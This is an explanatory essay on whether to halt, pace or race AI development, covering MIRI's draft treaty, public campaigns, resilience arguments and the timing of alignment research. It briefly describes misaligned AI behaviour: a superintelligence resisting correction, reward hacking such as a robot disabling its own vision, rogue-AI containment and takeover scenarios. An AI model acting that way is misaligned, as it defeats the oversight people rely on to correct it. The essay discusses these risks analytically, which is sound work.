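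Experienced researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause disaster. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a forum post, reduces the institute's reasoning to two premises, that people will build autonomous AI more capable than humans and that its goals won't match human goals closely enough. On this view it hardly matters whether the change takes a day or a century. According to the post, MIRI's pessimism also depends on a low opinion of how people behave under competition, so that they might fail even if alignment were fairly easy. Yet researchers such as Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano, who have also studied the problem for years, think disaster is much less likely. One reason for hope is that an AI trained to follow instructions might help its makers correct it at each stage of its development.

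Advocates of a halt can argue from a 10% chance of catastrophe without settling the dispute over how likely it is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, from AI that outperforms humans at everything. They add that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

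That comparison shows the risk is unacceptable by ordinary standards, but it doesn't show how much a halt would reduce it. If continuing carries a 10% chance of extinction, and an attempted halt carries 6% because it might collapse or drive development underground, the halt removes four percentage points of risk. That would still be an enormous gain, but it would have to outweigh what people lost by waiting.

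Proponents of a halt also argue that nobody could correct a failure afterwards. Engineers have made aircraft safer partly by studying crashes, but a misaligned superintelligence would have a reason to stop people from changing it or building a competitor, and by definition it would be much better than they are at planning. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a mistake. Amodei would reply that current models already show the relevant failures, which researchers can study while the stakes are lower. One of the main disagreements between supporters of the two strategies is therefore how far such lessons carry over to stronger systems.

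The last step in the argument is that nobody can say in advance where the danger begins, because developers can't confidently predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Scher and colleagues would therefore set the limit well below the levels they think dangerous, accepting the loss of some useful AI to reduce the risk of losing everything.

Advocates of a halt give the same answer to proposals to prepare now for a later stop, such as Carlsmith's "brakes". Waiting also makes a halt harder to enforce. There will be more chips, spread among more owners, and governments may have built secret data centres. Once a model can do great harm merely by running, inspectors will have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

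Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog too thick to see through. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 km/h, when the only safe course was to stop the car. After the November essay, he changed the figure to 85. Amodei had promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. By Häggström's estimate, this would gain 84 days if AI were six model generations from the point of no return and nothing else advanced during the waits. Amodei wants a law requiring waits of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has not offered to wait that long alone. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it unconditionally.

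Häggström compares AI development to driving in fog, where slowing down only postpones the fall because it doesn't help anyone see. Carlsmith compares it to a journey by explorers who have a weak flashlight and can melt the slime in front of them, so a slower pace makes the whole journey safer. Which comparison fits depends on how much researchers can learn about a dangerous system before they build it. Häggström's comparison also has only one car, although in his own account OpenAI is driving too. If any company's superintelligence could kill everyone, one company stopping would not make people safe, which is why MIRI wants a worldwide agreement.

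### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft relies on the scarcity of advanced chips to make a treaty enforceable, which Yudkowsky and colleagues had doubted in 2010.

The United States and China would join first, as the initial members of an Executive Council that would act only by consensus and could veto the decisions of the technical body that ran the inspections. Other countries would follow, partly because members could keep using AI chips under supervision while outsiders would lose the right to buy them. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept the rules without formally joining, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

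Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The main limits apply to the number of calculations used in training, known as floating-point operations or FLOP. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP allows up to a trillion trillion calculations.

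| Training run | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Developers may proceed without approval. |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers must hand over their code and data for review, use only listed methods and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site. |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | The agreement bans the run, unless the technical body grants an exception, for example for safety evaluations or medical technology. |
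| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | The agreement bans the run. |

The upper limit is deliberately below what developers had already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting limits below current levels, since it obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that would need further study.

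To enforce these limits, governments would move every large group of AI chips into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could secretly reach the lower limit of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models.

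Limits on compute wouldn't work for long without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. That is below the level that requires approval, and 16 H100s could train the model in about three days. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

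The draft therefore bans or controls research on more efficient training, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. It still allows people to develop AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing disease or driving cars. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They think enforcement is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 people who do such research, whom inspectors could interview, and because whistleblowers would receive protection and asylum. They admit that a few people working on a different approach to AI with common hardware might go undetected.

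A country that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and bombing data centres, even against countries that never joined. The draft requires such attacks to be a last resort, to be proportionate and to end when the threat does, and other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and would remain open to attack if it then pursued superintelligence.

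The record of nuclear treaties helps explain this severity. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. The world has so far survived those failures. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, the world could not survive even one such failure of an AI agreement, so an agreement as successful as the nuclear treaty would not be enough. But the provision for force is itself dangerous, because a strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start a war.

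The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might last decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have been solving problems for years, experts agree that the methods work, strong controls on misuse are in place, and a cautious, internationally monitored project is ready to take over development. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

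Part of the plan is already out of date. Scher and colleagues judged that running the models of August 2025 couldn't do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, so a halt that began today would also have to restrict how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues warned that monitoring this use would be more invasive and might be impossible.

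### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released a much shorter proposal, the Statement on Superintelligence, in October 2025. It calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people had signed it by November, including five Nobel laureates. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, and Yoshua Bengio signed it.

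The Statement requires scientific consensus as a test of safety and public support as a test of legitimacy, so a superintelligence that every expert thought safe would still fail if people didn't want it. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, complained in its press release that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity for permission. The Statement doesn't specify how to measure either condition, which probably made it easier to sign. People who want a five-year delay can support it, and so can people who expect the conditions never to be met.

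The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults, carried out from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. For "expert-level" AI, 40% wanted a halt until it was proven safe and 17% wanted no one ever to develop it. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible".

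Fortune (2025) quoted Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The survey doesn't support a claim that strong, because people who did not choose the fastest option may have been unsure or content with moderate speed. Respondents also didn't separate halting from pacing as sharply as campaigners do. In the same survey, 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 64% favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, so at least 37% supported both.

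The sponsor was campaigning for a prohibition, and respondents read a short description of superhuman AI before they answered, so the wording may have raised the figures. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, two of whom work at the institute, report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that a Reuters/Ipsos poll gave a similar result. Broad public unease seems well established, but it is much less clear how many people would still support a halt if it crashed the stock market or delayed a cure for a relative's illness.

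### The campaign in 2026

By September 2026 the idea had reached legislatures, with bills in both the United States and Britain (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the government to support Alex Sobel's bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

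Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI wrote that month that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot", meaning an incident serious enough to alarm people but not to destroy them. Miotti's case in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) rests mainly on timing. A government that waits for a worse accident assumes that the next one will be survivable and will leave time to respond.

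Miotti had already argued that companies could not be relied on to notice when to stop. In August, he and Bilge (2026) pointed to two developments at OpenAI in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*. The company had announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework, in one of its models. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed models against that framework. Other staff may have taken over the assessments. But a plan to stop at a threshold works only if somebody keeps checking whether models have reached it, so this was a bad time to disband the team responsible for checking.

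In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the AI race. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions.

In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Even if the suit fully succeeded, it would bind only those companies, and the United States would be halting alone unless other countries followed.

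### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed scenarios of AI's future, thinks a temporary halt by the United States alone could be worthwhile. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the project would prefer the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The country should resume only if the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race whatever happens, and then as slowly as it can without losing to China. This fallback, which the project calls Plan B, includes efforts to slow China down.

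The AI Futures Project prefers a deal called Plan A, which its *AI 2040* presents as a story. The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote when announcing the scenario that it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Companies publish all their AI research, so that other countries can see what they are doing and dozens of firms can catch up with the leaders. The firms then advance slowly together. The project recommends this plan but doesn't predict that it will happen. Lifland would also accept Plan S, an agreement along the lines of MIRI's draft.

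Plan A is closer to pacing than to a halt, since companies keep building more capable systems throughout. Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how long safety work will take. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them. He expects it to take many years, and no American lead over China is nearly that long.

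If the United States paused its own companies' development before talks began, it could more easily persuade Chinese leaders that it was not just trying to stay ahead. But the pause would use up the lead that Plan B depends on. If that lead is roughly six months, as MIRI estimates, and the negotiations take a year, the United States could return to the race level with China or behind it. The plan therefore works best if both sides can tell quickly whether a deal is possible, but treaties on far simpler weapons have taken years.

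### Political feasibility

Many people who fear misaligned AI still think a halt is impossible. The post on MIRI's strategy said there was "almost zero chance" that humanity would give up strong AI, and proposed working hard on alignment while slowing progress as far as possible. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected to the Statement on Superintelligence, arguing that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

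Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a halt does not exist, but argue that it could appear once leaders understand the danger, and that a draft agreement should be ready when it does. In the meantime, governments could take easier steps that a later halt would need, such as locating AI chips and setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing. The objection about China is also much weaker against a halt that binds China. Roussel and colleagues go further, arguing that a mutual halt can serve each country's own interests if its leaders are worried enough about losing control of AI.

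Alexander recalls that until about 2023 most people in AI safety thought a global pause had little chance, and that the public reaction to ChatGPT then made them more hopeful. Despite the bills and speeches, inspections of Chinese and American data centres are still a long way off, and the British government's refusal shows that even a sympathetic group of legislators may not get a national ban.

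Like a halt, the more ambitious forms of pacing, including Amodei's, need China to slow down too. Someone who thinks China will never agree has a reason to reject both those plans and a halt, which leaves only what the United States can do while it is still ahead.

### Who would hold power

A halt would give governments new powers to track chips, inspect data centres and question scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They reply that racing is worse, because a private company would probably build the first superintelligence and, if it was aligned, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. The AI Futures Project likewise argues that even if a race went well technically, its winners would command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months, and some of the options those systems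 offered them would amount to taking over the world.

This is a strong reply to anyone who would race, but a weaker one to supporters of pacing, who also want to prevent such concentration of power and would do it with less surveillance. It also barely addresses power between countries. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could amend the agreement without other members' consent and decide who received chipmaking equipment. Each could also block a finding that its own attack on another country had been unjustified, because the Executive Council acts by consensus. Adding members to the Council would spread this power, but give more countries a veto and make quick decisions harder.

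### How a halt would end

A halt that lasts until safety is proven might never end. Scientists may never agree that safety has been shown, and officials who would take the blame for a disaster have little reason to declare the danger over. Under MIRI's draft agreement, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place by refusing to relax them, though the other could withdraw after giving notice.

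Researchers would also face a practical problem, because they would have to show that their methods work on superintelligence while the agreement stopped them from building anything close to it. MIRI's draft leaves existing models available for study and allows exceptions for safety evaluations, so alignment research could continue. But this only partly answers Amodei's argument that people learn about dangerous AI by working with models capable enough to show the failures. An exception that allowed such models would also bring the dangers the halt is meant to prevent.

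Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and shorten it if the problem proves easier. They think even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. Conditions based on a record of solved problems are easier to meet than a demand for certainty, although someone would still have to decide which problems count.

Scher and colleagues worry at least as much about a halt that ends too soon. Leaders who suspected that a secret project was close to superintelligence might abandon the agreement and race to build it first. Such a race could start quickly because the draft agreement lets countries keep their chips. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might add a decade or more to the time a country needed to build superintelligence, but people would lose the AI they already have. They chose to keep the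 chips, accepting a less secure halt in the hope that more countries would agree to it.

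## The cases for building quickly and for relying on resilience

The main argument for building quickly is that China will never accept limits on AI, so the safest course is to stay ahead of China. People who favour speed also argue that heavy regulation protects large companies and delays useful products, and that a pause could end the investment AI progress depends on. People who rely on resilience worry less about the pace of AI research. They expect AI's effects to arrive slowly, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work, and they want to use that time to make society harder to hurt.

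### A lead over China as a safety measure

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. It might then improve so quickly that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and a dictator with that advantage might never lose power.

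Aschenbrenner also expected a lead to make the technology safer. He thought the most dangerous period would come when AI systems took over AI research. A country two years ahead could use part of its lead to work on alignment during that period, rather than rushing through it as it would have to with a lead of only two months. He therefore wanted American companies to guard their models and research much more closely, because a theft could eliminate the lead. Once the United States was clearly winning, he wanted it to offer China a deal.

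A lead helps in this way only if the developer is willing to give up some of it to work on alignment. A developer that uses its whole lead to build the next system sooner has no more time for alignment than one in a close race. And if nobody can align superintelligence, as MIRI expects with methods like today's, it makes no difference who builds it.

Most people are less certain than that, so they have to weigh one danger against the other. Suppose that without a race the United States has a 50% chance of building superintelligence before an authoritarian rival, and that whoever builds it has a 50% chance of aligning it. Racing raises the chance of building it first to 90% but cuts the chance of aligning it to 30%, because everyone hurries. Suppose also that an aligned superintelligence is worth 1 in democratic hands and that a misaligned one is worth 0. If an aligned one in authoritarian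 hands is also worth 0, racing is slightly better, with an expected value of 0.27 against 0.25 for not racing. If it is worth 0.1, racing is slightly worse, and if it is worth 0.5, racing is clearly worse, at 0.285 against 0.375.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who expects an authoritarian victory to bring a permanent and brutal dictatorship has reason to accept far more technical risk than someone who thinks the regime might soften.

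A developer might also be able to keep most of its lead while finding out whether its rivals would stop. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause in which one frontier company stops training more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if nobody follows. The company would lose only the time the trial took. But it would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really stopping, and Irving notes that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

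### What the US president has said

President Trump shares Aschenbrenner's belief that the United States must lead, but in public he has mostly focused on keeping that lead rather than using the time it provides to work on safety. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he sees AI as central to the competition with China and wants minimal regulation so that the United States stays dominant.

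Within two days of Amodei's September call for pacing, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen. But he was not against some guardrails, according to *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026).

On 14 September Trump was much harsher. ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) that he described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy" and called himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. He also called himself the "Hoax Buster" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026).

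On 29 September, Trump praised the AI industry's "tremendous self-policing" after six companies signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump vowed the same day not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. He also ordered the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

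Trump's tone softened in November. In an interview covered by Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked him whether the country should accept AI's risks to keep its lead over China. He replied that the dangers were manageable and that he would work with Democrats on safeguards, but that he did not want rules to leave the United States a distant second, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026). Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

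Trump's tone changed more than his policy. In September he accepted some guardrails, the day before he called the risks a hoax, and in late November he still opposed strong regulation. He moved from denying the danger to calling it manageable, which makes narrow safety rules easier for him to accept, but he has not said which rules he would support.

### Regulation, incumbents and useful technology

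Some safety rules cost a company about the same whatever its size. An audit that costs $10 million is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but could ruin a start-up that has raised $20 million. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that keep competitors out, which is one reason people such as Sacks distrust frontier companies that ask for regulation.

Legislators can partly solve this by exempting small developers. Even MIRI's draft treaty, one of the strictest proposals, would let anyone carry out small training runs without approval. But an exemption doesn't help a start-up that wants to grow large enough to compete at the frontier, where the rules would still favour established companies.

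Rules can also keep useful products from people. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) cite bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, the largest American operator of such cars, had found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. That month California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. Cars that crash less often overall can still make mistakes that few human drivers would make, so a regulator may have good reason to restrict them on some roads even if a general ban would lead to more deaths.

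In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) says she thinks people in AI safety worry far too much about excessive regulation. She argues that regulating too much would do tiny harm compared with regulating too little, and that badly designed rules usually cause unintended slowing. Her comparison is convincing for systems that could kill everyone, but it gives no reason to delay self-driving cars or AI legal advice. A government that accepted it could still regulate the training of frontier models strictly and most uses of AI lightly.

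### Whether a pause would become permanent

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the blogger wolajacy (2026) reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, writing that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". The blogger fears that AI development would never recover from a pause, and considers a future without superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

The argument starts from the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI improves mainly because developers use more compute. On this view, progress comes only from growing investment and Moore's law, the tendency of chips to hold about twice as many transistors every two years. Investment depends on momentum, the cost of debt and market sentiment, and investors are easily scared off. A pause would break the momentum and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period in which money and interest disappear. This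 has happened before, and another winter would leave only Moore's law to drive progress.

Even if all of this is right, progress would slow but not stop. At the growth rate Burden et al. report, compute for the leading systems increases tenfold in a little under three years. If it only doubled every two years, the same increase would take between six and seven years. The argument also leaves out better algorithms, although a treaty like MIRI's would restrict research on those too. Companies could still sell their existing models during most proposed pauses, so they would keep customers and some reason for investors to return.

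A pause might also last because governments never got round to ending it. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit, which may last until nobody can enforce them. But few people wanted those technologies badly enough to campaign for them. Many companies, patients and armies want more capable AI, so a government would face constant pressure to lift a ban.

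Grace finds the fear that a halt would become permanent hard to understand. She compares it to a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it. She suspects that people with this fear trust their own generation to decide well, but not later ones.

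The more dangerous it is to continue development, the more risk of a permanent pause is worth accepting. Suppose continuing carries a 10% chance of extinction and a pause would halve it. Even if a permanent pause were as bad as extinction, which is more than wolajacy claims, the pause would be worth it as long as its chance of becoming permanent was below about 5%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. A pause that halved that risk would be worth it even with a 30% chance of becoming permanent. To persuade people who put the danger as high as Irving does, wolajacy would have to show that a pause is likely to become permanent, and the evidence from investment and cloning doesn't show that.

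### Why organisations might set the pace

The case for resilience begins with a different forecast, which Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term allows for AI to have large effects. They reject the view, held by many optimists and pessimists, that AI is like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

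Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a technology from putting it to use. After researchers find a new method, companies have to build products with it, customers have to learn to trust those products, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. Factory owners, for example, gained little from just replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and redesigned the whole factory.

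Medicine has similar limits. Suppose it takes four years to discover a drug and eight years to test it. If AI reduced discovery time to almost nothing, patients would still wait eight years. More capable AI could not shorten the wait further unless trials changed. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want researchers to look for ways to change trials, such as testing drugs in computer simulations or reforming the agencies that approve drugs.

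That distinguishes them from people who want to protect existing professions and procedures from AI. They also disagree with the chief executives who expect a century of progress in a few years, and with many of those executives' critics, who focus on slowing capabilities. Kapoor and colleagues think both groups exaggerate how directly a more capable model changes the world.

Some organisations are already adopting AI faster than this forecast might suggest. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is quickly becoming integral to the core functions of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. One would expect operators of such systems to be among the most cautious users. They may be adding AI to existing work without reorganising that work, as factories first did with electric motors, but they can still become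 dependent on AI before it is safe.

### What resilience means in practice

Resilience is a society's ability to limit harm when something goes wrong and to recover afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They want it to become central, with alignment as one part of a wider set of protections, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. A criminal refused by one model can then try another, or alter a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses.

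Much of the protection therefore has to be outside the model. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a user who is advertising a product from one who is trying to steal a password. Email filters and web browsers are better placed to stop the theft, and they also stop thieves who don't use AI. The equivalent for biological weapons would be to screen orders for dangerous genetic material and detect outbreaks early.

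*Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, an essay by a Harvard computer scientist, makes a related case for detecting dangerous users as well as refusing their requests. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, someone who makes 100 attempts has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one answer. But if the company has even a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, it is just as likely to notice at least one of the 100, and it can then investigate. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and monitoring users this closely reduces their privacy.

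Such defences take time to build. AI that finds flaws in software is much more useful if companies already have a secure way to send repairs to every device. Even known repairs can take years to adopt. Experts knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used MD5 in 2020. Slow institutions delay the benefits of AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but they also delay the defences, and attackers can act before either arrives.

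### What they grant about automated research

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously enough to want early warning of it. They disagree with most forecasters about how to measure it. Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks where success is easy to check, such as making a program run faster. AI has improved rapidly at these tasks, but Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended work, in which a researcher must choose a worthwhile question and judge whether the answer means anything.

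Their project CRUX gives agents long, messy tasks of this second kind. In 2026, frontier agents tried to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The group plans to repeat the test with newer models, and will need to do so often because results about the best agents can be out of date within months.

The rejected papers are good evidence that those agents could not replace human researchers. They are weaker evidence that self-improvement is far off, because much of the work of building AI is easy to check. Engineers can measure whether a training program runs faster or whether a new method lowers a model's error rate. AI might enormously speed up this work while still poor at writing original papers.

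### Failures that leave no time to adapt

Societies usually become resilient by learning from failures. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* gives the example of aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million commercial flights. Deaths per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold, and AI developers don't have that long. The essay concludes that people can't rely on existing institutions alone to make AI safe.

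In *The Problem*, an introduction to MIRI's views, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect far less time than that. They point out that within a year AI went from never having beaten any professional Go player in a match to never losing one against the strongest. If AI improved as quickly at AI research, a developer might have a system far beyond human ability before governments had finished responding to the previous one. Slow change in hospitals and law courts would not delay this, because a company can use AI to build better AI inside its own data centres without waiting for anyone else to change. However, Go is one of the easiest cases for fast improvement because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and progress on open-ended work may be slower.

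Defenders of resilience can reply that even a very capable system needs money, machines and access to do much harm, and that people can limit all three. The attack on Hugging Face caused little damage, and better security would make a larger attack harder.

*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* goes further and claims that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. It compares such a system to North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear weapons. A state with those weapons could have dominated the world two centuries ago, but today other states are strong enough to contain North Korea. Similarly, many well-behaved AI systems with most of the world's compute might contain an unaligned one. The essay recommends that developers always spend a fixed and sufficiently large share of their compute on safety research, monitoring and protection.

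This defence works only if the other systems are on our side. If every developer trains its models in much the same way, a flaw in the method could affect the defenders as well as the attacker. The defence also assumes that the rogue system has rivals of similar strength, which may not be true if one developer's AI improves much faster than everyone else's. In either case, people would still need to have working alignment methods before the failure.

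Resilience is most useful against less extreme failures, such as criminals with capable models or a rogue system that is strong but not overwhelmingly so. Good defences could limit the damage and give people time to correct their mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that resilience can replace alignment, and a government could follow their programme while also limiting the pace of frontier development. Their test for recursive self-improvement could help the government decide when to do that, if it gave warning early enough.

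## Whether alignment research is best done early or left to later AI systems

Most plans for advanced AI depend on alignment research. For example, using well-behaved AIs to contain a rogue one works only if somebody already knows how to make AI behave well. People disagree, however, about when to do this research. Starting early gives researchers more time and lets them change the direction of the field while it is still small, while waiting lets them study the systems that actually need aligning and give much of the work to AI.

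### Ord's argument about timing

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the trade-off in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His argument for waiting is that people are nearsighted about the future. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then find that another danger mattered more, that a different part of the AI problem was critical, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Other things being equal, an hour of research is therefore worth more the later it is done.

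But some work is more valuable when done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, the sooner it changes course, the less effort it wastes. People who train early in their careers can use that training for longer. Recruiting compounds because new recruits bring in others, and Ord thought an early hour of it could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has "serial depth", meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before. Ord was least sure how much this mattered, since the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

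He guessed that research on a specific risk in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He therefore wanted people to spend the next decade mostly building up the field and then turn to specific research. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was real or earn the subject academic respect.

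Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave the same chance by 2050. His decade of preparation ended in 2024, and AI is now close enough that his own argument favours direct research. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, he argues that there isn't enough evidence to tell when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan their work as a portfolio, with some researchers preparing for AI that arrives within a few years and others working on projects that would be useful only if it takes longer.

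### What early research achieved

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute made one of the earliest technical attempts at alignment. From about 2014 its researchers worked mainly on mathematics, hoping to understand how a reliable agent would reason before anyone built one. For example, they asked how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't had time to check, such as the value of a very distant digit of pi. In 2016 they published a procedure called logical induction, whose estimates become more reliable the longer it runs. The mathematics was original, but the procedure is far too slow for practical use and did not give engineers a way to make neural networks safer.

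The institute had hoped for AI that people could understand from first principles, which deep learning did not provide. The forum post *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* gives another example of nearsightedness. Early writers on alignment expected that explaining human values to a machine would be very hard, but language models turned out to understand them rather well. That doesn't settle whether a more capable AI would act on those values.

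In January 2024 the institute announced a new strategy that put advocacy ahead of research. Its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Carlsmith quotes the announcement, in which Soares and Yudkowsky, two of the best-known early alignment researchers, said that people shouldn't attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first, for example by copying human brains into computers, and leave the problem to those smarter people rather than to better AI.

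Other early researchers worked on problems they could study in the systems they already had. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose lead author was Dario Amodei, described several of these, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing its task. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. Another was scalable oversight, the problem of how a weaker supervisor can judge and correct a more capable AI.

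In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a method for teaching a system tasks that are hard to specify. They showed people pairs of short video clips of the system's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a second model to predict those choices, then rewarded the system according to the predictions. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, including ChatGPT, and it became standard across the industry.

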